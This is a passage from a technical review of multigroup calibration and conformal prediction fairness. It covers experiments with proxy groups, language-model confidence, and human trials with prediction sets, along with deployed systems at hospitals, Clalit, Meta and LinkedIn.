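Bharti and colleagues tested their bound on the calibration error of risk scores for groups identified only by a proxy. They computed the bound for decision trees before and after multicalibrating the trees on the proxy groups.

| Prediction task | Hidden attribute | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance, California | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
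| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The datasets record race and sex, so Bharti and colleagues could confirm that the true errors were below the bounds. The proxies were often accurate. In the insurance data, a question about having given birth in the past year helped identify women, and a proxy predicted patients' sex from the X-ray images alone with an error rate of 2.7 percent.

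Adjustment barely improved the better-calibrated models, as in the tests by Hansen and colleagues. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12 without adjustment. Their measured error on the proxy groups was about 0.03, and most of the rest of each bound probably comes from errors in the proxies, since the proxy for white patients mislabelled 9.2 percent of people. Even a bound of 0.09 allows large errors in a small group.

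### Finding badly covered groups automatically

All these coverage tests start from a list of groups. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to find a group with low coverage, subject to a minimum size. They then calibrate additional prediction sets on the groups the network finds and merge them with the ordinary set.

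The first experiment used simulated psychiatric patients. Diagnosis was harder for women labelled "red" and men labelled "blue", so neither sex nor colour alone identified the hard group. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. Only the new method reached 90 percent coverage in the hard group at every sample size. An earlier method, which selects the worst-covered features, reached it with 500 examples when set to select two features, but its prediction sets were considerably larger.

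The results were similar on 12,960 nursery school applications, where the method predicts each application's priority. Xu and colleagues made one group, families with poor finances and certain parental occupations, hard to predict by adding random errors to its labels. Both experiments therefore show that the method can find a large pattern that the researchers planted, but they don't show how often real data contain such patterns. Merging prediction sets can only enlarge them, so some of the extra coverage comes from less informative predictions.

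Xu and colleagues also show why an audit may miss a badly covered group. In another simulation with 90 percent coverage overall, they searched for the worst-covered region that contained at least a fifth of the data. The worst region with straight boundaries had 74.8 percent coverage, and the worst with curved boundaries had 67.4 percent. A more flexible search is more likely to find a real problem, but it is also more likely to pick out an unlucky part of the sample, so an auditor should check the result on fresh data.

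### Language models

Researchers have also tested the confidence scores that accompany language models' answers. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied biographies written by language models. They split each biography into single factual claims and grouped the biographies by their subjects' characteristics, such as sex. Each biography could belong to many groups.

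Experiments on text generated by language models tested calibrated scores for single claims and a conformal method that deletes doubtful claims until everything left is correct with a chosen probability. Standard versions of both worked well over the whole dataset but not within groups. Adding group information consistently improved the results within groups and preserved the overall guarantee. These results support multigroup methods more strongly than the tests on tables of personal records do, perhaps because the raw confidence of language models is often poorly calibrated.

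In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested whether mentioning a patient's identity changes a model's answers. They took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and added a sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. Each of nine models answered every question ten times, and its confidence depended on how much the ten answers agreed. The table shows the changes for four models. The Brier score measures the squared error of the confidence.

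| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy change, "heterosexual" / "homosexual" | Brier score change, "heterosexual" / "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 / −2.9 points | +14% / +29% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 / −7.2 points | +14% / +32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 / −3.1 points | +9% / +11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 / −1.4 points | −2% / +6% |

The "heterosexual" sentence serves as a control, since any irrelevant addition might distract a model. It accounts for almost half of the rise in the Brier score for the first two models. The remaining difference has the same direction for all nine models. Without a list of options, GPT-5.1 correctly named liver disease as the cause of a patient's kidney failure in one case. After the word "homosexual" was added, it named HIV with high confidence, although nothing in the case suggested an infection.

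Testoni and Calixto also report that combining sexual orientation with religion does more damage than either alone. Their figures support this only in part. Adding a religion or atheism to the "homosexual" sentence lowered accuracy further in 15 of 27 comparisons but worsened the Brier score in only 11. The Brier score also rises when a model makes more mistakes, so it does not isolate calibration. Because the experiment changes one sentence about otherwise identical patients, it measures the effect of mentioning a group, which may differ from the error among the group's real members.

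Calibration also varies with the language of a question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compared six models on sentences with gendered pronouns and found that Gemma-2 had the worst calibration.

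The most recent test uses groups that are not demographic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, predicted whether answers by the model Qwen3-8B were correct. They started with a predictor multicalibrated for question topic, then looked at answers about computer security with a confidence of 70 to 80 percent.

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
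|---|---|---|
| Model considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All others | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Both | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The topic as a whole looks calibrated because two large errors cancel. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or checked a step. On four question-answering benchmarks, this lowered the squared error by 4.5 to 15.0 percent compared with using topics alone. Even a correction that used only the reasoning groups improved calibration within topics. A developer may therefore be able to improve calibration for the groups it needs to protect by adding other groups, although they did not test this for demographic groups.

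### Recorded groups and small samples

Researchers can test only the groups they can identify in a dataset. Much of the evidence from tabular data about people comes from the American Community Survey. It supplies all 80 tasks used by Halevy and colleagues, seven of the 11 datasets in the MCGrad benchmark, and at least one dataset in each of the papers by Hansen and colleagues, Bairaktari and colleagues, and Bharti and colleagues. Text datasets often contain no information about the people involved. In the online comments, for example, the groups depend on whom a comment mentions, and the writer may belong to a different group.

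Most experiments on partial membership start with definite labels and hide them. Each person in the income data lives in only one state, so a weight of 0.5 is a probability of membership that the researchers can check against the hidden label. Hansen and colleagues treat multiracial people as a separate group, which corresponds to the mixed category described earlier. None of these experiments assigns fractional weights for mixed ancestry or degree of disability, and none compares ways of counting partial members.

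Small groups also make the reported errors uncertain. In the medical data of Hansen and colleagues, a group at the minimum size of 0.5 percent would have about 55 people, including any used for training. With an outcome rate of 17 percent, the standard error for 55 people is 5 percentage points. The worst of 10 to 20 groups tends to be one whose error is inflated by chance, so part of the 0.083 reported for a good model may be noise. The size of the improvement from a correction also depends on how error is measured. For the decision tree on these data, the game-based correction reduced the worst group's error from 0.261 to 0.156 when Hansen and colleagues sorted scores into bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 with the smoothed measure.

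## Experiments with people who use prediction sets

A prediction set usually goes to a person who must choose one answer. Two groups can have the same coverage but benefit unequally if one group's sets are larger, because a doctor may do better with a list of two diagnoses than with a list of six. In preregistered randomised trials with 600 people, Cresswell and colleagues found that equalizing coverage across groups made the benefits less equal.

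### Three tasks and four kinds of help

The trials had three tasks, with 200 participants in each.

| Task | Possible answers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second | 20 | Younger, middle-aged, older, age unknown |
| Name the occupation of a person from a short biography | 10 | Women, men |
| Name the emotion in an actor's voice | 8 | Women, men |

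The groups describe the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, and the participants could belong to any group. Within each task, participants were randomly assigned to one of four arms. One arm received no help. The other three saw prediction sets with a target coverage of 90 percent, built in one of three ways: with marginal coverage, with equalized coverage, or by a method that fixes the average set size. Participants could choose an answer outside the set. After 20 practice items, each participant answered 50 more and earned a penny for each correct answer. This gave 30,000 answers in total, not counting practice.

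Cresswell and colleagues measured benefit by the odds of a correct answer, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose people without help are right 60 percent of the time about both group A and group B (odds of 1.5). With prediction sets, they are right 66.7 percent of the time about A (odds of 2) and 62.5 percent about B (odds of 1.67). The sets multiplied the odds by 1.33 for A and by 1.11 for B, so the ratio between the groups is 1.33/1.11 = 1.2. A ratio of 1 means both gained equally. With more than two groups, the ratio compares the group that gained most with the one that gained least. The statistical model also adjusts for the difficulty of each item and for the correlation between answers from the same participant.

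The table shows how much the sets multiplied the odds for each group. An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from 1 at the 5 percent significance level.

| | Marginal coverage | Equalized coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| Photographs: middle-aged | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46* | 1.91* |
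| Biographies: men | 1.63* | 1.44* |
| Voices: women | 1.34* | 1.43* |
| Voices: men | 1.36* | 1.12 |

The ratio between groups was higher under equalized coverage in every task. It was 1.51 instead of 1.26 for photographs, 1.33 instead of 1.12 for biographies, and 1.28 instead of 1.01 for voices.

Some of these figures are imprecise. Equalized coverage seems to have made participants worse at classifying older people and people of unknown age, but neither estimate (both 0.91) is significant, and the ratio of 1.51 depends on them. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs show older people, so participants in each arm gave about 160 answers about them. The ratios are descriptive and were not tested for significance, and dividing the largest gain by the smallest will usually give more than 1 even if the sets help everyone equally. The agreement between the tasks is stronger evidence, although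 three results would all fall in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight.

### How equal coverage could lead to unequal benefits

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the prediction sets. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the sets for the same photographs and reported them by age group, which shows the steps in that explanation.

1. The model classifies younger people more accurately than older people. With one threshold for everyone, the sets covered 95.3 percent of the younger group and 84.6 percent of the older group.
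2. Separate thresholds brought coverage to 92.0 and 89.0 percent.
3. To achieve this, the average set for older people had to grow from 2.91 to 4.31 occupations, while the average set for younger people shrank from 2.17 to 1.62. Sets with a single occupation became more common for younger people, rising from 50 to 67 percent, and disappeared for older people, who had previously received them 19 percent of the time.
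4. People answer more accurately when a set is short, and most accurately when it contains one option. The group that was already easier therefore gains more.

The third step follows almost directly from how the sets are built, since for a given model and misfit measure, coverage can rise only if more options enter the sets. *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* (Broden, Simson and Kern, 2026) likewise found that reducing uncertainty can conflict with achieving coverage within groups. The fourth step is a claim about how people behave, and the trials support it less consistently. The table gives the largest difference between any two groups in coverage and in average set size, next to the ratio of benefits.

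| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Size gap | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-size | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| | Marginal | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Equalized | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-size | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | Marginal | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equalized | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-size | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |
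| | Marginal | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Equalized | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Equalized coverage produced by far the largest gap in set size in each of the three tasks, and the most unequal benefits in two of them. The direction of the change also fits the explanation. In the biographies and the recordings, men were harder to predict than women. They gained slightly more than women under marginal coverage, but clearly less under equalized coverage, which made their sets longer.

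Set size cannot explain the difference between women's and men's gains with the average-size sets for biographies. Women and men received sets of practically the same size, yet the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.91 for women and 1.42 for men, almost exactly as they did under equalized coverage. Cresswell and colleagues also compared the most and least improved groups in each arm. The difference in accuracy gains correlated with differences in set size and in the frequency of single-option sets, but not with differences in coverage or in how often participants chose an answer from the set. This correlation is based on only nine arms and is probably due in large part to the three with equalized coverage, where the size gaps were large.

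### Language models in place of people

Cresswell and colleagues proposed equal average set size as a rival standard. Liu and colleagues replaced the participants with language models so that they could compare more methods than trials with people would allow. They gave the models the same kinds of items, with and without prediction sets. The human trials cost £1,500 in payments, while 60,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini about biographies cost 82 cents. Liu and colleagues also added a fourth task, placing people from US census data in one of ten income brackets, with race defining the groups.

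Two of the additional methods do not use group membership. One sorts the possible answers into clusters of similar difficulty and sets a threshold for each cluster. The other limits the size of the sets and lets coverage vary. The table shows the ratio of benefits, with the human results for comparison.

| | Photographs | Biographies | Voices | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, marginal coverage | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.01 | |
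| People, equalized coverage | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.28 | |
| Models, marginal coverage | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Models, equalized coverage | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Models, thresholds by answer cluster | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Models, limited set size | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Liu and colleagues validated the stand-in by checking that it ranked the first two methods, marginal and equalized coverage, as people did. In all three shared tasks, both the models and the people had a higher ratio under equalized coverage. But the sizes of the models' ratios match the people's poorly and depend on the model. On the biographies, the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, had ratios of 1.50 for marginal and 1.66 for equalized coverage.

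The ranking on the biographies also depends on a statistical adjustment. When Liu and colleagues analysed GPT-4o-mini's answers the same way as the human answers, the order reversed, with 1.27 for marginal and 1.10 for equalized coverage. They then adjusted for how often the model's answer came from the set, because language models tend to follow the sets more closely than people do. This concern is sensible, but they introduced the adjustment partly to make the results agree with the human ones, so the agreement is a weaker test of whether the model can stand in for people. The adjustment may also remove part of the effect being studied, since the size of a set can influence whether an answer falls inside it. GPT-4o-mini seems good enough for choosing which methods to test on people, but it cannot replace those tests.

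In each task, methods with smaller gaps in set size tended to benefit the groups more equally, but methods with smaller gaps in coverage tended to benefit them less equally. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers prioritize equal set sizes. Each trend is based on five methods, and there are exceptions. In the photograph task, using answer clusters halved the size gap compared with marginal coverage, but the ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.14. In the income task, limiting the set size made the groups' average set sizes almost identical, but the ratio was still 1.20.

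In the income task, equalized coverage made the benefits of prediction sets slightly more equal than marginal coverage did, because it left hardly any benefit. The average set grew from 5.35 to 7.16 of the ten brackets, and the model's accuracy fell from 20.4 to 14.9 percent, about what it achieved without prediction sets.

### The case for equal coverage

Making prediction sets the same size across groups can leave some groups below the target coverage. When Liu and colleagues limited the size of the sets for photographs, the sets contained about 3.5 occupations on average for every age group. They missed the true occupation for 14.3 percent of older people and 5.4 percent of younger people, although the target was 10 percent for everyone. The test data included 91 older people, so chance could account for their shortfall from the target, but it is a less likely explanation for the whole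 gap between the two groups. The limited sets were also less useful, raising the model's accuracy from 74.0 to 75.5 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for sets with marginal coverage.

Whether a missed answer or a long set does more harm depends on the user. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) describe two extremes in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*: an expert who checks every option and recognises the right one if it is there, and a guesser who picks an option at random.

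| | Expert is right | Guesser is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, 85% coverage | 85% | 42.5% |
| Four options, 90% coverage | 90% | 22.5% |

The expert does better with the longer sets and the guesser with the shorter ones. Ding and colleagues simulated mixtures of the expert and the guesser on photographs of plants and animals. Sets calibrated separately for each species were very long and worked well only when most decisions followed the expert's pattern. The participants who had one second to look at a photograph probably behaved more like the guesser than a specialist with time to order tests would.

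The trials also counted every wrong answer equally. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* objects to accuracy as a general measure of decisions because mistakes can have very different consequences. A doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely. If a set omits melanoma, the patient may lose valuable time, whereas an unnecessary option may lead only to another test. In such a case, a group with lower coverage faces the more serious risk, even if its sets are as short as everyone else's.

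*Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way average set size can mislead. A group may have short sets on average only because many of its members work in occupations that are easy to predict. For example, if 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men work in an easy occupation and the rest work in a hard one, women will have shorter sets on average even if set sizes are the same for men and women within each occupation.

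| | Women's average set | Men's average set |
|---|---|---|
| Easy occupation | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Hard occupation | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Both | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Women have shorter prediction sets than men overall but longer ones within each occupation. A developer who equalized the overall averages by lengthening women's sets would increase their disadvantage relative to men in the same occupation. Gao and colleagues found such reversals in data on biographies, incomes and time use. Most of the strong reversals disappeared after the researchers reweighted the groups to make them more comparable.

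Equal coverage for women and men overall can similarly hide differences within occupations. Gao and colleagues calibrated women and men separately on the biographies and still found a coverage gap of 16.1 percentage points between them in one occupation. Their remedy raises the misfit scores of the better-covered sex in each occupation, lowers those of the other, and then recalibrates each sex. This reduced the largest gap to 9.0 points and barely changed the average set size. Although the team includes Cresswell, it made coverage its main target, reasoning that conformal prediction directly guarantees it.

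Equal set size seems the better standard when people choose quickly from the set and all mistakes are about equally harmful. Equal coverage has the stronger case when leaving the correct answer out of the set is dangerous and the user can check every option.

### Overlapping and partial members

The trials assign each photograph to one age group and each biography or recording to one of two sexes. An older woman in a photograph counts only as an older person. The trials treat the 304 test photographs (of 1,400) labelled "age unknown" as a separate group instead of giving each person a probability of being young or old. The income task also treats people of two or more races as a separate group.

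The trials and the follow-up therefore do not show how people use sets built for overlapping groups or with fractional weights. When a threshold is a sum of group terms, a person in several hard groups receives several increases, as the older women did in the hospital example. Her sets would be among the longest, so if the proposed mechanism is right, the people who use them might help her least. A half member would receive half of each increase and might fall somewhere in between.

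## Observations of deployed systems

Most prediction systems in daily use are proprietary, so outsiders can rarely check how well they work for different groups. The available evidence comes from researchers who gained access to a system's records and from organisations that describe their own systems.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. For its programme, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

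| | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (percentile) | 52 | 50 | |
| Average yearly cost | $8,442 | $7,540 | 12% |
| Chronic illnesses, all patients | 1.90 | 1.20 | 58% |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The score predicts a patient's future health care costs, and black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. But the black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Healthcare Dive puts this spending gap at $1,801 a year, which must refer to patients with similar health, since black patients cost more on average overall.

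Calibration compares scores with the outcome the developer chose, so a calibrated score keeps any bias in that outcome. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,600 on black patients, and a score is calibrated for cost within each group. Among patients with a predicted cost of $8,000, white patients then have four illnesses on average and black patients have five. Adding black women or older black patients to the groups audited would not help, because there is no error in predicted cost to find. Prediction sets have the same limitation, since cost ranges can have 90 percent coverage in every group and still misrepresent how ill people are.

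Multicalibration could even make such a score worse. A cruder score that overestimated black patients' costs might reflect their medical needs fairly well, but multicalibration would lower it to match what the health system spends on them.

The remedy is to choose a better outcome to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The number of active chronic illnesses is one option, but it may have a milder version of the same problem, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the records. The black patients made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94) despite being sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood sugar and blood pressure.

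Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as black as black, whatever other race they gave, but counted people as white only if they gave no other race or ethnicity. Someone who belonged partly to both groups therefore counted only as black. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying people with several racial or ethnic identities. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme, and even calibrating the score to illness would not test that assumption.

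### Clalit's COVID-19 model

Clalit Health Services insures about 4.5 million people, more than half of Israel's population. In mid-March 2020, shortly before the country's first COVID-19 death, it began using a model to predict which members would die if infected. Clalit had no records of individual COVID-19 patients to train it on. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (Barda, Riesel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the model was built.

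1. They trained a baseline model on records from before the pandemic to predict who would be hospitalised with a severe respiratory infection or sepsis within a year. It used 24 characteristics, such as age, earlier illnesses and laboratory results.
2. They took death rates among confirmed COVID-19 cases, by age and by sex, from a report by the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and adjusted them for differences between the Chinese and Israeli populations.
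3. They shifted the predictions for each age and sex group until every group's average was within 1 percent of its target. This took several rounds because the groups overlap.

The baseline model ranked people within each group, and the Chinese data set the level of risk. Barda and colleagues call the third step multicalibration, but in the terms used here it is multiaccuracy. Multicalibration would have required death rates at each level of predicted risk, which were not in the Chinese report. The team had also planned to add groups defined by existing illnesses but doubted the quality of the Chinese data on those illnesses.

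By July 2020, Clalit could test the predictions on 4,179 members with confirmed infections, of whom 143 had died. In a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the patient who died a higher risk about 94 percent of the time. The table compares the model with the list of risk factors that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to define high-risk patients.

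| Rule | Patients marked high-risk | Share of all deaths they account for | Share of them who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of at least 10% | 8% | 71% | 30% |
| Predicted risk of at least 5% | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| CDC risk factors | 40% | 98% | 8% |

Age probably explains much of this success, since the patients who died were 80 on average and the others 43. The correction had its largest effect on the predicted level of risk. The baseline predictions of COVID-19 deaths were far too low, and the corrected ones were much closer to the observed rates.

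That comparison pools all patients, so it does not show whether the model was calibrated within each age and sex group. Only five of the 3,091 patients under 60 died, which is too few to assess calibration for younger people.

At Clalit, care providers telephoned the members with a predicted risk of at least 10 percent, about 4.3 percent of those over age ten, to explain the danger and the importance of social distancing. Members with a risk of 5 to 10 percent got a text message. The predictions also helped doctors decide whom to test first and which patients to reconsider for hospital admission. The study measured how accurate the predictions were, but not whether these steps saved lives.

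Barda and colleagues consider the lack of individual data the most serious limitation of their approach, because a health system could start using a poor model without being able to test it. Clinicians at Clalit reviewed the predictions by hand before the launch. This review gives some protection but cannot replace a test on real outcomes.

### Heart disease and fractures

In the COVID-19 model, the correction served mainly to combine two sources of data. Another study by the Clalit group, Barda, Yona and colleagues' *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, used it for its original purpose of repairing a model that fits some groups badly. The study examined two established medical scores: the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict heart attacks and strokes, and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures. It defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity,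 socioeconomic status and immigration history.

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, reports on a correction applied to a heart score and a fracture score, each with data on more than a million people. Every group had at least 5,000 members, and the researchers held out 30 percent of the data for testing. For each group, they compared the average predicted risk with the observed rate as a ratio, where 1 means the two match. After the correction, the 20th and 80th percentiles of this ratio across the groups were 0.97 and 1.07 for the heart score and 0.95 and 1.03 for the fracture score. The variance between groups fell by roughly 95 percent or more for both scores, and the scores distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before.

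These results are better than most from the benchmark datasets, perhaps because the groups were large and the two scores came from other populations. But the ratio measures only a group's average, and the minimum size excludes small minorities. The test data came from Clalit's own members, so the correction might work less well elsewhere. The study was retrospective, so it can show better predictions but not better treatment.

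A correction may stop working when patients or medical practice change. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) point out that theory suggested multiaccuracy would still protect groups after such a change, but that researchers had not tested this on data.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) examined a model in use at a New York hospital system. Logistic recalibration, a simple correction that adjusts all scores with a single curve, improved calibration both overall and across patient groups. This is consistent with Hansen and colleagues' advice to try simple methods first.

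### MCGrad at Meta

Meta uses MCGrad, the boosting method from the benchmark described earlier, on hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions per second. A developer lists the features to protect, such as age and country, but does not define groups. MCGrad then trains small decision trees to correct the model's predictions, using these features and the model's current score as inputs. Because the score is an input, a tree can pick out, for example, users under 25 in one country with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, which is the kind of combination multicalibration checks. Correcting these scores can create errors elsewhere, so the next round trains new trees on the corrected scores. MCGrad stops when another round would not improve the predictions on held-out data. If the first round does not help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

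Developers on one of Meta's platforms compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on 27 models in A/B tests, which run two versions of a model side by side on live traffic. For 24 of the models, the version with MCGrad was significantly better on the chosen metric, and Meta adopted it.

These tests measured predictive performance, with no results reported by demographic group. The main metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which rises when a model ranks more of the true positives near the top. For the four models with exact figures, it improved by 1.4 to 33.4 percent. MCGrad can improve PRAUC because it learns from the features again, whereas Platt scaling cannot because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The tests show that a second round of learning improved most of these models, but the gains may have gone mainly to users whom the models already served well.

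Meta evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad on a second platform, and the results have the same limitation. Log loss measures prediction error and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Measure | Models that improved | Median change | Change for the worst tenth of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 88.7% | −1.4% | +0.02% or more |
| PRAUC | 76.7% | +0.3% | −2.1% or worse |
| Calibration error | 86.0% | −54% | +7.6% or more |

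The large drop in calibration error was measured across all users together, and an overall improvement can hide harm to a small group. Suppose log loss falls by 2 percent for 99 percent of users and rises by 50 percent for the other 1 percent. If both groups started with the same log loss, overall log loss falls by about 1.5 percent, slightly more than the median improvement in the table. MCGrad's stopping rule would not prevent this, because it also depends on the average loss over all users.

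The evidence that MCGrad helps groups comes from the public benchmark, where it reduced multicalibration error by more than half on average. It probably does something similar at Meta, since the algorithm is the same and the datasets are large, but the production figures do not confirm this. Some models also became worse. The developers examined a sample of these and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations.

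*MCGrad* also explains why multicalibration had previously seen little use in industry. Many engineers found it hard to say which groups mattered, and they would try a method only if it worked without tuning and did not reduce overall performance. MCGrad meets these demands by finding the groups itself, although whether an algorithm should choose them is also a moral question.

### Surnames and addresses as group weights at LinkedIn

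LinkedIn does not know which demographic groups most of its members belong to. Only about 6 percent of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and they may differ from the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company estimates the missing information. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of this method in production.

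The estimates come from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method first developed for research on health care disparities. It combines two tables from the 2010 US census. One gives the share of people with a surname s who belong to each racial or ethnic group r, and the other gives the share of each group who live in an area g, roughly a ZIP code. The probability of belonging to group r is then

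P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the groups.

For example, suppose there are only two groups, and 60 percent of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40 percent to group B. If 2 in 100,000 members of A and 6 in 100,000 members of B live in a particular area, the products are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for B. Someone with this surname who lives there therefore has a 1/3 probability of belonging to A and a 2/3 probability of belonging to B, although A was more likely based on the surname alone. In a mock example by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, a person called Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an 89 percent probability of being Hispanic.

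LinkedIn uses these probabilities as group weights in an average and never assigns anyone a single race. The table shows how four people's weights would be used to estimate how often a classifier wrongly flags members of each group.

| Person | Weight for group A | Weight for group B | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
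| Total weight | 2.0 | 2.0 | |
| Weight of those wrongly flagged | 1.2 | 0.8 | |
| Estimated rate | 60% | 40% | |

All the fractions here are probabilities, not shares of ancestry. One of BISG's six categories is for people of multiple races, so a person with one black and one white parent belongs to that category rather than half to each group.

Two teams at LinkedIn carry out the calculation without showing each other their data. One team has the race probabilities and the other has the outcomes in encrypted form. The encryption lets the first team add up weighted outcomes without reading them, and the teams decrypt only the totals.

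Osoba and colleagues measured bias in two ranking systems. The first ranks members, and they checked whether, depending on race, people placed lower in the list turned out to be more relevant than those just above them. They combined black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and found no significant bias in the top six ranks. The second system recommends items to members. They compared recommendation quality across all six categories and found that the confidence intervals overlapped, which they count as low bias.

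Neither measurement tests calibration. Osoba and colleagues have designed a test that compares the average outcome at each score between groups, but LinkedIn has not yet deployed it. The test's weights do not use the outcome, so it could miss real errors, as in the earlier example of 200 people with identical features.

The results are only partly reassuring, because several parts of the method make a disparity harder to detect. For example, when a surname and address fit several groups about equally well, the person counts almost equally toward each group's average, which pulls the averages together.

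The privacy measures add to this effect. To protect respondents' identities, LinkedIn randomly changes about 5 percent of the survey answers and reduces any probability above 0.825 to below that level. Even a member who has stated her race therefore counts as a partial member of her racial group. Suppose two groups of equal size have true rates of 70 and 30 percent, and everyone has a weight of 0.825 in their own group and 0.175 in the other. The estimated rates are 63 and 37 percent, a gap of 26 points instead of 40. The actual effect should be smaller, since only about a tenth of the BISG estimates are above the limit.

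Overlapping confidence intervals are also a lenient criterion. For two independent estimates with the same standard error, the 95 percent intervals separate only when the difference is about 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is significant in a direct test. Some extra caution makes sense when comparing six groups, but the criterion can miss moderate gaps. The intervals also reflect only the error from sampling members, not the errors in the race estimates.

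BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false. Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that Asian Americans called Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in certain neighbourhoods, such as Koreatown in Los Angeles. Other researchers have found that the estimates are less accurate for younger people, perhaps because the census tables are old. They have also found that the six categories are too broad to reveal some disparities. The tables describe the US population as a whole, and LinkedIn has not adjusted them to its own members.

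Osoba and colleagues checked the estimates against the survey answers. Adding first names hardly helped. Using first names and surnames without addresses slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept the addresses. But the survey is an imperfect standard because the members who answered it clearly do not represent the whole membership. About 35 percent of white respondents and 33 percent of black respondents held senior positions, while the BISG estimates for a random sample of US members were 23 and 22 percent. The gap between the groups is similar in both sources, but the levels are very different.

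The measurements also exclude people outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. These exclusions probably explain why, in the test of recommendations, every group's quality score was less than 80 percent of the score for the full test data. The comparison between groups may still be valid for the people included, but it does not show how well the system works for everyone else.

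## Surveys, official categories and law on who belongs to which group

LinkedIn's race estimates start from census tables, and much of the experimental evidence on tabular data comes from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau also runs. Both use the race the bureau finally recorded for each person, which can differ from the boxes the person ticked. A guarantee of calibration or coverage applies to the recorded group, so it can hold for that group and still fail for the people who say they belong to it.

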